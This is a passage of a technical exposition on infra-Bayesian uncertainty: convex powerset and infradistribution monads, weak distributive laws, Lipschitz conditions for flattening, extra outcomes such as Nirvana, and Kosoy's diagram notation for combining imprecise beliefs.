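If the payoffs for a, b, c and d are 4, 2, 1 and 3, Murphy picks b from A and c from B. The expected payoff is then ½·2 + ½·1 = 1.5 at t = ½ and ¼·2 + ¾·1 = 1.25 at t = ¼. The flattened belief gives the payoff the smaller value, 1.25, which Murphy reaches at the corner ¼b + ¾c.

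The union is convex even though we never took a convex hull at the end. Suppose one member is a mixture of points μ_S ∈ S with weights Q(S), and another is a mixture of points μ′_S ∈ S with weights Q′(S). If we mix the two members, the weight on each S is the same mixture of Q(S) and Q′(S). Rescaling the contribution from S to total weight 1 gives a mixture of μ_S and μ′_S, which lies in S because S is convex. The new weights form a distribution in 𝒮 because 𝒮 is convex too.

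The relabelling that broke the obvious rule no longer causes a problem. With a fair coin, flattening and then applying g₁ gives every distribution on {a, b}. Applying g₁ before flattening gives the same result, because g₁ makes A and B the same set and the coin then has no effect. Crisp infradistributions are the closed-set version of this monad. The monad is not commutative, as the example of the two unrelated coins showed.

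### Convex semilattices

Equations give a second description of the same monad. A convex semilattice is a set with an operation x ⊔ y for free choice and an operation x +ₚ y for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The operations satisfy:

| | Free choice | Probabilistic choice |
|---|---|---|
| Associativity | (x ⊔ y) ⊔ z = x ⊔ (y ⊔ z) | (x +ₛ y) +ₚ z = x +ₜ (y +ᵣ z), with t = ps and r = p(1 − s)/(1 − ps) |
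| Commutativity | x ⊔ y = y ⊔ x | x +ₚ y = y +₁₋ₚ x |
| Idempotence | x ⊔ x = x | x +ₚ x = x |

One further equation, distributivity, connects the two kinds of choice:

x +ₚ (y ⊔ z) = (x +ₚ y) ⊔ (x +ₚ z).

On the left, Murphy chooses between y and z after the coin has ruled out x, while on the right he decides before the toss which he would choose.

These equations present the convex powerset monad, which means that its algebras, the structures in which we can evaluate every element of CX consistently, are exactly the convex semilattices. In CX, ⊔ takes the convex hull of the union and +ₚ takes the weighted sum. Expressions built from outcomes in X with these operations describe the sets in CX, and two expressions are provably equal exactly when they describe the same set. Distributivity expands the original case, (a ⊔ b) +½ (c ⊔ d), into the four plans.

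No equation mentions convexity, but it follows from the others. By idempotence and distributivity,

x ⊔ y = (x ⊔ y) +ₚ (x ⊔ y) = x ⊔ y ⊔ (x +ₚ y) ⊔ (y +ₚ x).

If we add another x +ₚ y to the right side, idempotence absorbs it, so

x ⊔ y = x ⊔ y ⊔ (x +ₚ y).

Offering Murphy x and y therefore already offers him every mixture of them.

The real numbers form a convex semilattice if x ⊔ y is the minimum and x +ₚ y is the weighted average px + (1 − p)y. A payoff f assigns a number to each outcome, and exactly one extension of f to all of CX respects both operations. This extension assigns to each set the lowest expectation of f over its members, which is the worst-case value h(f). If x ⊔ y is the maximum instead, the extension gives the best-case value.

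Bonchi and Santamaria (2021), in *Convexity via Weak Distributive Laws*, derived the same convexity law for weights that need not sum to 1, so their sets contain measures instead of distributions. For instance, x₁ ⊔ x₂ ⊔ (x₁ + 3x₂) describes the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 3). They also allow the empty set. If one part of a sum is empty, the whole sum is empty, because there is no way to pick an element from every part.

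Mio and Vignudelli extended the monad to metric spaces. They measure the distance between two convex sets with the Hausdorff distance, based on the Kantorovich distance between distributions. The Kantorovich distance is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They proved that flattening never increases distances, and gave a version of the equations that tracks how far apart two expressions are.

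### Dropping one equation

Convex sets also arise from Beck's method if we require only three of its four equations. A natural swap that satisfies those three is a weak distributive law. Gabriella Böhm first studied such weakenings, and Richard Garner found that one kind suits monads of this sort. In 2020 Alexandre Goy and Daniela Petrişan applied that kind to probability and free choice in *Combining probabilistic and non-deterministic choice via weak distributive laws*.

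They drop equation 1, which required certainty about a set to become the set of certainties about its members. Plotkin's argument used it for both g₁ and g₂. The weak swap allows Murphy to randomise within each set:

swap(Q) = {Σ Q(A)·μ_A, with μ_A any distribution on A}.

If Q is certain of {a, b}, the result is the set of all distributions on {a, b}, whereas equation 1 would allow only δ_a and δ_b. If every set has only one member, Murphy has no choice to randomise, so equation 2 still holds.

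We can repeat Plotkin's test on this rule. For the fair coin Ξ, the weak swap returns all distributions with total weight ½ on {a, b} and ½ on {c, d}. Pushing them forward along g₁ or g₂ gives every distribution on {a, b}, which is also what the weak swap of the relabelled coin returns. Pushing forward along g₃ gives only ½a + ½b, as equation 2 requires.

A weak law does not make all of PΔ a monad, because the missing equation is one of those needed for certainty to act as a unit. A short calculation identifies the sets that do form a monad. If we take a set S of distributions, treat it as certain, apply the weak swap and average the resulting distributions over distributions, we get the convex hull of S. Repeating the calculation changes nothing, since a convex set is its own hull. The combined monad keeps the sets that this calculation leaves unchanged, which are the convex ones.

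The weak swap returns infinitely many distributions even for {a, b}, so its sets of options can't all be finite. Bonchi and Santamaria explain that a natural candidate for finite sets fails for their version with general weights. They instead start from the full powerset and restrict the result to convex sets with finitely many generators.

### Powerdomains and previsions

Similar monads existed in domain theory long before weak distributive laws. Domain theory orders the possible meanings of a program by how much information they give about its result, and a powerdomain is the domain-theoretic counterpart of the powerset. Regina Tix and Michael Mislove independently combined powerdomains with probability around 2000, and Tix later developed the theory with Klaus Keimel and Plotkin. Their construction starts from a space in which we can add elements and multiply them by nonnegative numbers.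 As Varacca and Winskel describe it, the elements of the new space are, roughly, the convex subsets of the original space, and a free choice between two of them is the convex hull of their union.

Goubault-Larrecq (2025), in *Distributing Retractions, Weak Distributive Laws and Applications to Monads of Hyperspaces*, showed that weak distributive laws produce several such monads on topological spaces. Continuous valuations, which give weights to open sets, take the place of distributions. The result depends on which kind of set represents free choice:

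| Sets of options | Combined monad | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth hyperspace | Superlinear previsions | Worst-case values |
| Hoare hyperspace | Sublinear previsions | Best-case values |
| Plotkin hyperspace | Forks | Both |

A prevision F is a functional that assigns a value to each payoff. It is superlinear if F(f + g) ≥ F(f) + F(g) and F(af) = a·F(f) for a ≥ 0. The lowest expectation over a set of distributions is an example. A sublinear prevision satisfies the same conditions with the inequality reversed. A fork is a pair consisting of a superlinear prevision and a sublinear one.

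Goubault-Larrecq had earlier derived the combined monad directly from a weak distributive law and then identified it, which took a long and technical manuscript. His 2025 paper starts from the monad one expects to find. It uses two maps, one from sets of valuations to previsions and one back. In the worst-case version, the first map sends a set to the prevision that gives each function's lowest expectation over the set. The second sends a prevision to the largest set with those lowest expectations. Going from a prevision to a set and back changes nothing, while going from a set to a prevision and back takes a form of convex hull. LF-duality connects functionals and sets of a-measures in much the same way.

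Goubault-Larrecq calls the two maps a distributing retraction if they satisfy six conditions, and he proved that distributing retractions correspond one-to-one with weak distributive laws. The law is an ordinary distributive law exactly when the two maps are inverses of each other. The method also describes the algebras of superlinear and sublinear previsions. For compact Hausdorff spaces, Quentin Aristote had found a weak law between closed sets and Radon probability measures, and Goubault-Larrecq identified its combined monad as the monad of normalised forks.

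### A machine-checked version

Errors are easy to make in this area, and one led to a formal proof. In 2011 Jeremy Gibbons and Ralf Hinze proposed equations for reasoning about programs with both kinds of choice. They assumed distributivity and that a coin toss after a step can be moved before it. If the step contains a free choice, moving the toss lets Murphy see the coin before he chooses, as when coin y landed before coin x.

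Together the two assumptions imply distributivity in the opposite direction:

x ⊔ (y +ₚ z) = (x ⊔ y) +ₚ (x ⊔ z).

Worst-case values violate this equation. With x = ½, y = 0, z = 1 and a fair coin, the left side is min(½, ½) = ½ and the right side is ½·0 + ½·½ = ¼. Keimel and Plotkin proved that if we impose the equation anyway, x +ₚ y equals x +_q y for all p and q strictly between 0 and 1, so the exact probability no longer matters. Combining a fair coin with itself shows how this begins. By idempotence, x +½ y equals (x +½ y) ⊔ (x +½ y), which expands to x with weight ¼, y with weight ¼ and x ⊔ y with weight ½. With three copies, the weight on x ⊔ y rises to ¾.

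Gibbons and Hinze's examples did not rely on the faulty assumption, but it was still unclear whether the remaining equations were consistent. In *A Trustful Monad for Axiomatic Reasoning with Probability and Nondeterminism* (2020), Affeldt, Garrigue and colleagues showed that they are by building a monad that satisfies them in Coq, software that checks every step of a proof. They adapted a construction from Kwok-Ho Cheung's 2017 thesis that first adds probabilistic choice to a set of outcomes and then adds free choice to the resulting convex space. The monad consists of nonempty convex sets of distributions. They describe it as the first formalisation to combine the two kinds of choice while keeping probabilistic choice idempotent, and they also used it to check a complete treatment of the Monty Hall problem.

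One of their shorter examples is a version of the matching game with two coins. A program tosses a coin that lands "true" with probability p, makes a free choice between "true" and "false", and reports whether the two agree. The possible reports are {true, false} if the coin shows "true" and {false, true} if it shows "false", which are the same set. By idempotence, the coin toss can be removed, and a Coq proof confirms that the program equals a free choice between "true" and "false". With indexed valuations, the two programs would differ.

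## A belief about beliefs: the infradistribution monad

A landowner wants to know whether a new well will strike water. One geologist puts the chance between 0.2 and 0.6, and another puts it at exactly 0.5. Based on their past work, the landowner thinks the probability that the first geologist is the one to trust is between 0.3 and 0.7.

The geologists' beliefs are

k₁(f) = min(0.2f_water + 0.8f_dry, 0.6f_water + 0.4f_dry),

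k₂(f) = 0.5f_water + 0.5f_dry.

The landowner's belief is about which of these is correct, so it is an infradistribution over □X, where X contains the two outcomes "water" and "dry":

Φ(F) = min(0.3F(k₁) + 0.7F(k₂), 0.7F(k₁) + 0.3F(k₂)).

Here F is a payoff that depends on which belief is correct. To bet on the well itself, the landowner needs a single belief over X. Each belief k gives a payoff f on the well a value k(f), and these values form a payoff on □X. Flattening applies Φ to that payoff:

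flat(Φ)(f) = Φ(λk.k(f)).

A ticket that pays 1 for water is worth 0.2 under k₁ and 0.5 under k₂. Murphy gives the first geologist the most weight he can, 0.7, so the ticket is worth 0.7·0.2 + 0.3·0.5 = 0.29. A ticket that pays 1 for a dry well is worth 0.7·0.4 + 0.3·0.5 = 0.43, so the chance of water is between 0.29 and 1 − 0.43 = 0.57.

We get the same range if we treat the geologists as the first stage and push the landowner's belief through an infrakernel. In general, if an infrakernel K is continuous as a map into □Y, we can compute K∗(h) by pushing h forward along K, which gives a belief about beliefs, and then flattening the result. Flattening is itself the pushforward through the infrakernel that sends every belief to itself.

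### The three laws

The unit sends a point x to the infradistribution ηₓ(f) = f(x), which represents certainty about x. The monad laws then follow directly from the flattening formula.

1. Certainty about a belief p flattens to p, because evaluating λk.k(f) at p gives p(f).
2. A belief about certainties flattens to the original belief. Replacing each outcome x in p by ηₓ and flattening gives p(λx.ηₓ(f)) = p(λx.f(x)) = p(f).
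3. For a third-level belief Ψ, which is a belief about beliefs such as Φ, flattening the outer levels first and flattening the inner levels first both give Ψ(λΦ.Φ(λk.k(f))).

Relabelling outcomes also commutes with flattening, since both orders give f the value Φ(λk.k(f∘g)).

None of these calculations uses monotonicity, concavity or normalisation, so they hold for every function that turns payoffs into numbers, including ones that make no sense as beliefs, such as f ↦ f(x)². These functions form the continuation monad, which sends X to the set of all functions from (X→ℝ) to ℝ. Programmers use this monad to represent a computation by what it does with the rest of the program, called its "continuation". Here the continuation is the payoff.

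Cleo Nardo's essay *Uncertainty in all its flavours* proposes a correspondence between kinds of uncertainty and monads, with the continuation monad as one example. In the continuation monad, a belief is anything that turns the utility of each outcome into a utility for the present, before the outcome is known. The essay also explains how to translate beliefs from other monads into this one. Suppose a monad T has a consistent rule for turning a belief about a number into a number. To value a payoff f, we push a belief over X along f to get a belief about the size of the payoff, then apply the rule. For sets of distributions, the rule "take the lowest average" gives the worst-case expectation.

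So the laws need no further proof. We still have to check whether flattening is always defined and always returns an infradistribution.

### Composing infrakernels directly

Kosoy and Appel's category of Polish spaces and infrakernels avoids beliefs about beliefs. To compose K from X to Y with L from Y to Z, we evaluate the later stage first:

(K then L)(x)(f) = K(x)(λy.L(y)(f)).

The identity arrow is the unit, x ↦ ηₓ. Composition is associative because both ways of bracketing K, L and a third infrakernel M give K(x)(λy.L(y)(λz.M(z)(f))). An infradistribution h over X is an arrow from a one-point space to X, because an infrakernel with one input picks out one infradistribution. Composing that arrow with K gives the pushforward K∗(h).

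Kosoy and Appel presented this as unfinished work and noted that infradistributions also form other categories that behave differently. One reason for caution is that this category isn't the Kleisli category of a monad on Polish spaces. The bound on an infrakernel's Lipschitz constants prevents it from being one.

### An unbounded payoff

Kosoy and Appel proved that □X is a Polish space whenever X is, under the distance between infradistributions introduced for infrakernels, so we can form infradistributions over □X. They also proved that if infradistributions converge in this distance, the values they give to any fixed payoff f converge, so λk.k(f) is a continuous function on □X. But this function need not be bounded, and an infradistribution can only evaluate bounded payoffs.

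The following counterexample isn't from their posts, but it needs only their definitions. Let X have one point, so that a payoff is a number c, and let

kₙ(c) = min(c, nc), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

Under kₙ, Murphy can choose a weight of 1 or n. Each kₙ is an infradistribution that leaves positive payoffs unchanged, but kₙ(−1) = −n, so the function λk.k(−1) has no lower bound.

We might hope to extend Φ to such payoffs, and sometimes we can. If kₙ has probability 2⁻ⁿ, a payoff of −1 is worth −(½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + …) = −2. This is an ordinary infinite mixture with an expected Lipschitz constant of 2. But if kₙ has probability 1/(n(n+1)), the value would be

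−(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which diverges. These probabilities do sum to 1, so Φ is a perfectly good probability distribution over beliefs that we cannot flatten.

The same sequence shows why infrakernels aren't the Kleisli arrows of a monad. A Kleisli arrow from the natural numbers to Y is a continuous function from the natural numbers to a space of beliefs over Y. Every function on the natural numbers is continuous, so every sequence of beliefs would be an arrow. But n ↦ kₙ is not an infrakernel, because the Lipschitz constants of the kₙ have no common bound.

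Flattening works if Φ depends only on beliefs in some compact set, because Kosoy and Appel showed that a compact set of infradistributions has a common Lipschitz bound. The landowner's belief is an example, since it involves only two geologists. But a monad has to flatten every belief about beliefs, so it needs a bound that applies to all infradistributions.

### A Lipschitz constant of 1

If we admit only infradistributions k with a Lipschitz constant of at most L, then |k(f)| ≤ L·‖f‖ for every k, so the function λk.k(f) is bounded. But flattening multiplies Lipschitz constants. For example, k₂(c) = min(c, 2c) and Φ(F) = min(F(k₂), 2F(k₂)) each have a constant of 2, but the flattened belief assigns −4 to −1, so its constant is 4. Flattening therefore preserves the bound only if L² ≤ L. Normalisation rules out constants below 1, so L must be 1.

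□₁X denotes the set of infradistributions over X with Lipschitz constant 1. We can show that these form a monad on Polish spaces by combining Kosoy and Appel's published theorems with a few short calculations they do not give. First, □₁X is a closed subset of □X, because a limit of infradistributions in □₁X has the same Lipschitz bound, so □₁X is Polish too. Next, flat(Φ) must satisfy the five conditions for an infradistribution. Four of them, monotonicity, concavity, normalisation and the Lipschitz bound, follow as they did for the semidirect product.

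To show compact almost-support, let K be a compact set of beliefs that is an ε-almost-support for Φ. Because K is compact, a theorem of Kosoy and Appel gives a compact set D in X that is an ε-almost-support for every belief in K. If f and f′ agree on D, their values differ by at most ε·d(f, f′) under beliefs in K and by at most d(f, f′) under any other belief. After applying Φ, the results differ by at most 2ε·d(f, f′).

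The unit, relabelling and flattening must also be continuous, since the laws require us to push beliefs forward along them. Flattening is continuous because it doesn't increase distances. The distance between infradistributions k and k′ divides each difference |k(f) − k′(f)| by max(1, ‖f‖, Li(f)), so the function λk.k(f) on □₁X is Lipschitz with a constant of at most this maximum. The function is also bounded by ‖f‖, so its denominator in the distance between Φ and Φ′ is no larger than the denominator for f. Hence flat(Φ) and flat(Φ′) are no further apart than Φ and Φ′. The unit doesn't increase distances either. For relabelling along a continuous map g, we can replace the metric d on X by d(x, x′) + d(g(x), g(x′)), which is still complete and gives the same convergent sequences. Under this metric g doesn't increase distances, so pushing beliefs forward along g doesn't either.

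Crisp beliefs have a constant of 1, and they form a smaller monad inside this one. If Φ and all the beliefs k are crisp, then

flat(Φ)(c + af) = Φ(λk.(c + a·k(f))) = c + a·flat(Φ)(f),

so the flattened belief is crisp as well. The unit is crisp, and so are limits of crisp beliefs. On sets, this is the closed-set version of the convex powerset monad.

### Payoffs between 0 and 1

In the first version of the theory, every payoff and its value lie between 0 and 1, so the function λk.k(f) is bounded whatever the Lipschitz constants are. But the flattened belief can still fail to be an infradistribution.

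On a one-point space, let kₙ(c) = min(nc, 1), again with probability 1/(n(n+1)). The flattened belief assigns the value 0.052 to a payoff of 0.01, about 5 times the payoff, and the value 0.0075 to a payoff of 0.001, over 7 times the payoff. This ratio grows without limit as the payoff shrinks, so the flattened belief has no Lipschitz constant.

A constant of 1 solves this problem too, and the proof is shorter. If X is a compact metric space, the infradistributions with a constant of 1 form another compact metrisable space, in which beliefs converge exactly when their values for each payoff converge. The functions λk.k(f) are then continuous by definition, and so is flattening.

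The [0, 1] version also allows fewer unusual beliefs. If the Lipschitz constant is 1, every constant payoff keeps its value, so the only belief about a single point is the ordinary one. With unrestricted payoffs, k(c) = min(c, (1 + c)/2) also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it assigns the value 1.5 to a constant payoff of 2. The monad includes this belief even though it isn't C-additive.

Appel published a monad of this kind in domain theory, after Filan suggested that one might exist. He wanted to represent uncertainty about the results of computations, including computations that never finish. His spaces are compact, have a countable base of open sets, and satisfy a strong form of local compactness. His beliefs are inframeasures with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, for payoffs either between 0 and 1 or anywhere above −∞. The unit is the one given above, and his other operation, pushforward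 along an infrakernel, combines relabelling and flattening.

Appel fixed the constant at 1 for a different reason. His proof requires the infimum of any family of beliefs to be a belief, but an infinite family with growing constants can have a discontinuous infimum. Fixing the constant at 1 also keeps values from falling to −∞, because if a payoff is never below −m, no such belief can value it below −m.

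In return, his spaces of beliefs are themselves domains of a well-behaved kind, so we can define a space in terms of beliefs about itself. For instance, if E is a domain of observations, the equation

D = □(E × D)

describes hypotheses that give a belief about today's observation together with the hypothesis that applies tomorrow. Appel showed that equations of this sort have a least solution. The corresponding construction for ordinary probability, the probabilistic powerdomain, is harder to use in this way. It destroys much of the order structure that the best-behaved domains have, and whether some suitable class of domains is closed under it is a known open question, the Jung–Tix problem. Infradistributions keep more of that structure because any family of them with a constant of 1 has an infimum.

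### Two extra outcomes

*Uncertainty in all its flavours* describes the infradistribution monad more simply. It adds a best and a worst outcome to X and takes nonempty convex sets of distributions over the enlarged space X + 2. The best outcome is "Nirvana", a fictional result so good for the player that Murphy always avoids it if he can. The essay argues that this is the smallest monad that combines free choice, probability and reward, and tentatively identifies it as Kosoy's.

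The ingredients are easy to combine because extra outcomes, unlike sets, have a distributive law with every monad. This law leaves a belief over X unchanged and turns an extra outcome into certainty about that outcome.

To compare these sets with infradistributions, let all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and give the best outcome a payoff of 1 and the worst a payoff of 0. A distribution over X + 2 gives X some weights m, the best outcome a probability b and the worst outcome whatever remains. Its expected payoff is m(f) + b, which is the value of the a-measure (m, b). The probabilities can't exceed 1 in total, so the a-measures that we can represent are exactly those with

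m(1) + b ≤ 1.

That excludes the Double weight belief about the train, which has an option of total weight 2. It also excludes the Fee belief, even though its Lipschitz constant is 1. Murphy's second option in the Fee belief is (0.2, 0.8; 0.1). Its weights already add up to 1, so no probability is left over to supply the reward of 0.1, whatever the payoff of the best outcome.

Updated beliefs can also break the limit, as the one with a total weight of 5/3 does. In that case the excess comes entirely from the final division. The player with the bag of coins saw heads, and Murphy's options before dividing were:

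| Belief after heads, before dividing | Options for (A, B; reward) | Two extra outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Tails worth 0 | (0.225, 0.225; 0), (0.675, 0.075; 0) | tails becomes the worst outcome |
| Tails worth ½ | (0.225, 0.225; 0.275), (0.675, 0.075; 0.125) | tails splits equally between worst and best |
| Tails worth 1 | (0.225, 0.225; 0.55), (0.675, 0.075; 0.25) | tails becomes the best outcome |

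All of these fit, and a player who skips the division makes the same choices. The extra outcomes then record the value of the discarded branch.

We could shrink the Fee belief in the same way, by dividing all its weights and rewards by 1.1, but this doesn't extend to beliefs about beliefs. If we divide one geologist's belief by 1.1 but not the other's, flattening gives the first too little influence. No single factor works for every infradistribution, because total weights and rewards have no upper limit.

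### Equations for the extra outcomes

The essay presents its monad by the equations of a convex semilattice with a top and a bottom. In the usual sense of those words, this adds two laws to the ones for free and probabilistic choice:

x ⊔ best = x, x ⊔ worst = worst.

Both hold for a worst-case value, because Murphy gains nothing from being offered the best outcome and always takes the worst one if he can. But they don't hold for convex sets of distributions over X + 2, where the set containing only certainty about x differs from the set that also allows the best outcome.

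Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli (2020), in *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination*, work out this distinction for one extra outcome, ⋆, which represents a program that has stopped. They compare three monads:

| Sets of options | Equations for ⋆ |
|---|---|
| Nonempty convex sets of distributions over X + 1 | none |
| The same, but closed under moving probability to ⋆ | x ⊔ ⋆ = x |
| Convex sets of distributions over X, possibly empty | x ⊔ ⋆ = x and x +ₚ ⋆ = ⋆ |

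The second row follows from distributivity. If ⋆ adds nothing to y, then

x +ₚ y = x +ₚ (y ⊔ ⋆) = (x +ₚ y) ⊔ (x +ₚ ⋆),

so a set that contains a mixture of x and y may as well contain the same mixture with y replaced by ⋆. The essay's equations therefore describe a smaller monad than its sets do, because they treat some different sets as the same belief.

The Cap belief shows the effect for payoffs up to 1. Its options are (0.5, 0.5; 0) and (0, 0.5; 0.5). The second is the first with the 0.5 probability of a punctual train moved to the best outcome. The law x ⊔ best = x makes the second option redundant, so the belief becomes an ordinary fair coin, as it was in the first version of the theory.

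The essay points out another gap, in the size of the sets. Kosoy and Appel allow sets that are not the convex hull of finitely many distributions. With three outcomes, for example, the distributions form a triangle, and a disc inside it has infinitely many extreme points, so equations for combining two beliefs at a time can't describe it. The essay notes that with no limit on the size of the sets, no collection of equations presents the monad, even with infinitely long expressions. It suggests restricting the size as an approximation.

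### One extra outcome

In the comments on the essay, one reader preferred a version of the theory that uses "homogeneous ultracontributions". A contribution, or subdistribution, assigns nonnegative weights that add up to at most 1. We can turn it into a distribution by giving the missing weight to a single extra outcome, ⊥. The sets in this version are nonempty, convex, topologically closed and closed under moving probability to ⊥, so the monad is nearly the same as the one in the second row above. The main difference is that Mio and colleagues require each set to have finitely many corners.

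The prefix "ultra" refers to taking a supremum, which is the right choice if we measure losses. Let the loss be 1 − f and give ⊥ a loss of 0. Murphy then looks for the contribution m with the largest expected loss, and

1 − sup m(1 − f) = inf (m(f) + 1 − m(1)).

Each contribution m thus corresponds to the a-measure (m, 1 − m(1)), whose weight and reward add up to 1. The cohomogeneous infradistributions are those whose options all have this form, so this monad covers them for payoffs up to 1, along with some beliefs that fail normalisation. It can represent the player's belief after heads if tails is worth 1. It cannot represent it if tails is worth 0, because the weights and rewards then add up to only 0.45 and 0.75, and there is no worst outcome to which the rest could be assigned. It still cannot represent the Fee and Double weight beliefs.

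The commenter reads ⊥ as a contradiction between the player's assumptions and what the player has observed. An observation can then be an arrow from X to a one-point space, where the arrow sends x to ⊥ if x conflicts with the observation. The commenter sees no natural opposite of a contradiction, so no reason for a second extra outcome. The nearest candidate is the set of all contributions, but that set assigns the value ½ to a constant payoff of ½, whereas certainty about the worst outcome assigns it 0. The essay's author replies that the two extra outcomes can be read either as hypotheses consistent with no observations and with all observations, or as games that end with the best and worst rewards, and that these readings are algebraically equivalent. The commenter accepts the equivalence but still considers the version with two extra outcomes irregular.

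A contradiction can also be represented by the empty set. Lynch (2023), in *Is the Kleisli category of the infradistributions monad a copy-discard category?*, does this for sets of distributions and calls the resulting Kleisli category InfraStoch. Any mixture with the empty set is empty, which is the law x +ₚ ⋆ = ⋆ in the third row of the table. This law corresponds to a Nirvana with infinite payoff, since even a small chance of an infinite payoff has infinite value.

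That law is too strong for updating. Lynch notes that a one-point space then has only two beliefs, the ordinary one and the empty set, so an observation can only be possible or impossible. With contributions, the one-point space has a belief for every total weight from 0 to 1. Observing heads can send type A to 0.9 and type B to 0.3, which preserves the likelihoods the player needs.

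## Several beliefs at once: diagrams and parallel composition

A scanner and a human inspector each check every part a factory makes. Half of the parts are good and half are faulty. The scanner passes a good part with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.1. The inspector passes a good part with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and a faulty one with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. If the two disagree, the factory calls a supervisor.

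In this small network, the source produces a part, the scanner and the inspector each receive its state (good or faulty), and a last step compares their verdicts. We can draw the network with a box for each kernel and a wire for each outcome that passes between them. We can use semidirect products to calculate how often the factory calls the supervisor, but they require us to put the kernels in order, and the drawing doesn't show whether the scanner or the inspector comes first.

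Suppose the scanner comes first and the part is good. Murphy can react to the scanner's verdict. To avoid a call, he makes the inspector as likely as possible to pass the part if the scanner passed it, and as unlikely as possible if it didn't. The chance of a call is 0.9·0.1 + 0.1·0.7 = 0.16. To cause a call he does the opposite, which gives 0.9·0.3 + 0.1·0.9 = 0.36. The numbers for a faulty part are the same, so the chance of a call lies in [0.16, 0.36].

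Now suppose the inspector comes first and passes a good part with probability p. The scanner's probabilities are fixed, so the chance of a call is 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, which ranges from 0.18 to 0.34. Faulty parts again give the same range. The drawing therefore has two different values, [0.16, 0.36] and [0.18, 0.34].

### What a diagram requires

A monad T is commutative if, for every belief p over X and unrelated belief q over Y, drawing x from p and then y from q gives the same element of T(X×Y) as drawing y first and then x. Ordinary distributions are commutative in this sense because both orders give p(x)·q(y), and so are nonempty finite sets because both orders give the set of all pairs. The infradistribution monad is not commutative, since the two direct products differed for the two unrelated coins.

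In a diagram, we can slide a box along its wires without changing any connection. Write f⊗g for two boxes side by side. Sliding is harmless if the interchange law holds:

(f⊗g) then (f′⊗g′) = (f then f′)⊗(g then g′).

If some of these boxes are plain wires, the law implies that running f before g, running g before f and running them side by side all give the same result. A category is called monoidal if it has a side-by-side product that obeys this law, along with rules for grouping and trivial wires. It is symmetric monoidal if wires can also cross. In a premonoidal category, we can run one box at a time beside idle wires, but the order can matter. Infrakernels form a category of this weaker kind.

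The factory's network also needs to copy the part's state so that both the scanner and the inspector receive it. A copy-discard category is a symmetric monoidal category in which every wire can be copied and discarded. Swapping two copies changes nothing, copying either copy again gives the same three copies, and discarding one of two copies leaves the original wire.

A Markov category also requires that running any box and discarding its output be the same as discarding its input, so we can delete an inspector whose verdict nobody uses. *Deriving Program Logics from Distributive Monoidal Categories* (2025) explains that the Kleisli category of a commutative monad on a category with ordinary products is a copy-discard category. If the monad is also affine, meaning that there is only one belief about a one-point space, the Kleisli category is a Markov category. *Random Variables, Conditional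 Independence and Categories of Abstract Sample Spaces* (2025) uses this fact for several kinds of uncertainty.

Crisp infradistributions are affine but not commutative. General infradistributions are not commutative either, and they are not affine because k(c) = min(2c, (1 + c)/2) is a second belief about a one-point space. Terminology varies, and *Partial Markov Categories* (2025) reserves the name "Markov" for categories that also have conditionals, in which every joint arrow splits into a first stage and a kernel. Joint infradistributions don't always split this way, as the example of two machines with a common fault showed.

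### Can beliefs about two coins be combined?

*Uncertainty in all its flavours* treats the lack of commutativity as a serious objection to infra-Bayesianism. For each kind of uncertainty, the essay considers how to combine beliefs about two unrelated elections into a belief about the pair. It takes this to require a commutative monad and concludes that infra-Bayesian beliefs about two unrelated coin tosses can't be combined. An agent would then be able to have such beliefs only about the world as a whole, and couldn't learn about parts of its environment separately and put the results together.

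The essay extends the objection to imprecise probability, because a commutative monad that contains both free choice and probabilistic choice has to conflate them. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, give a short derivation. In a commutative affine monad, the two operations are idempotent and we can exchange their order:

(a ⊔ b) +½ (c ⊔ d) = (a +½ c) ⊔ (b +½ d).

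If neither operation depends on the order of its arguments, then

x ⊔ y = (x ⊔ y) +½ (x ⊔ y) = (x ⊔ y) +½ (y ⊔ x) = (x +½ y) ⊔ (y +½ x) = x +½ y.

A free choice would be the same thing as a fair coin.

The essay is right about the monad, but the beliefs can still be combined using either of the two direct products or the free product, which make different assumptions about how the coins are connected. An agent can keep separate beliefs about two components and take their free product when a payoff depends on both, which gives a cautious but usable result. The monad lacks a symmetric product that also agrees with running the two stages one after the other. The user has to specify which kind of "unrelated" they mean, which is never necessary in probability theory.

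### Kosoy's diagrams

Kosoy devised a notation that makes the user say it, and wrote it down at a Topos Institute workshop in January 2023. It covers infrakernels between compact Polish spaces whose values are closed convex sets of distributions. Its parts are:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Letter ("parent vertex") | an infrakernel |
| Circled letter or number ("child vertex") | one output of an infrakernel |
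| Squiggly line | connects an output to the infrakernel that produces it |
| Solid arrow | passes an output, or an input of the whole diagram, to an infrakernel as an argument |
| Dashed arrow | leads from an output to an infrakernel that doesn't take it as an argument but must respect its limits once that output is known |
| Slash through an output | the output is forgotten at the end |

Murphy chooses a joint distribution μ over all the outputs, subject to one condition for each infrakernel K. Given the values of all the outputs that have an arrow into K, solid or dashed, the distribution of K's own outputs must belong to the set that K assigns to its arguments. The diagram's value is the set of all such μ, with the crossed-out outputs projected away.

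If two infrakernels have no inputs, one produces x and the other y, and there are no arrows between them, μ only has to have the right projections. This gives the free product. A dashed arrow from x to the infrakernel for y requires y's distribution to stay within its limits after we learn x, which gives the direct product with x first. Dashed arrows in both directions give epistemic independence.

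For the factory, solid arrows run from the part's state to the scanner and the inspector, and from the two verdicts to the comparison. We cross out the state and the verdicts. With no arrow between the scanner and the inspector, Murphy can correlate their verdicts as he likes. For a good part, he can choose this distribution:

| | Inspector passes | Inspector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner passes | 0.6 | 0.3 |
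| Scanner rejects | 0.1 | 0 |

The kernels allow the scanner to pass the part with probability 0.9 and the inspector to pass it with probability 0.7, and the two can then disagree with probability 0.4. If the inspector instead passes it with probability 0.9, Murphy can make the two always agree. The same holds for faulty parts, so the diagram gives the range [0, 0.4] for the probability of disagreement.

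Adding a dashed arrow from the scanner's verdict to the inspector gives [0.16, 0.36], the same result as when the scanner came first. Adding a dashed arrow from the inspector's verdict to the scanner gives [0.18, 0.34].

Arrows can also form a loop, and then there may be no suitable distribution. For example, if one infrakernel copies x to y and another sets x to the opposite of y, no μ meets both conditions, so the set is empty.

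### The ⋈ composition

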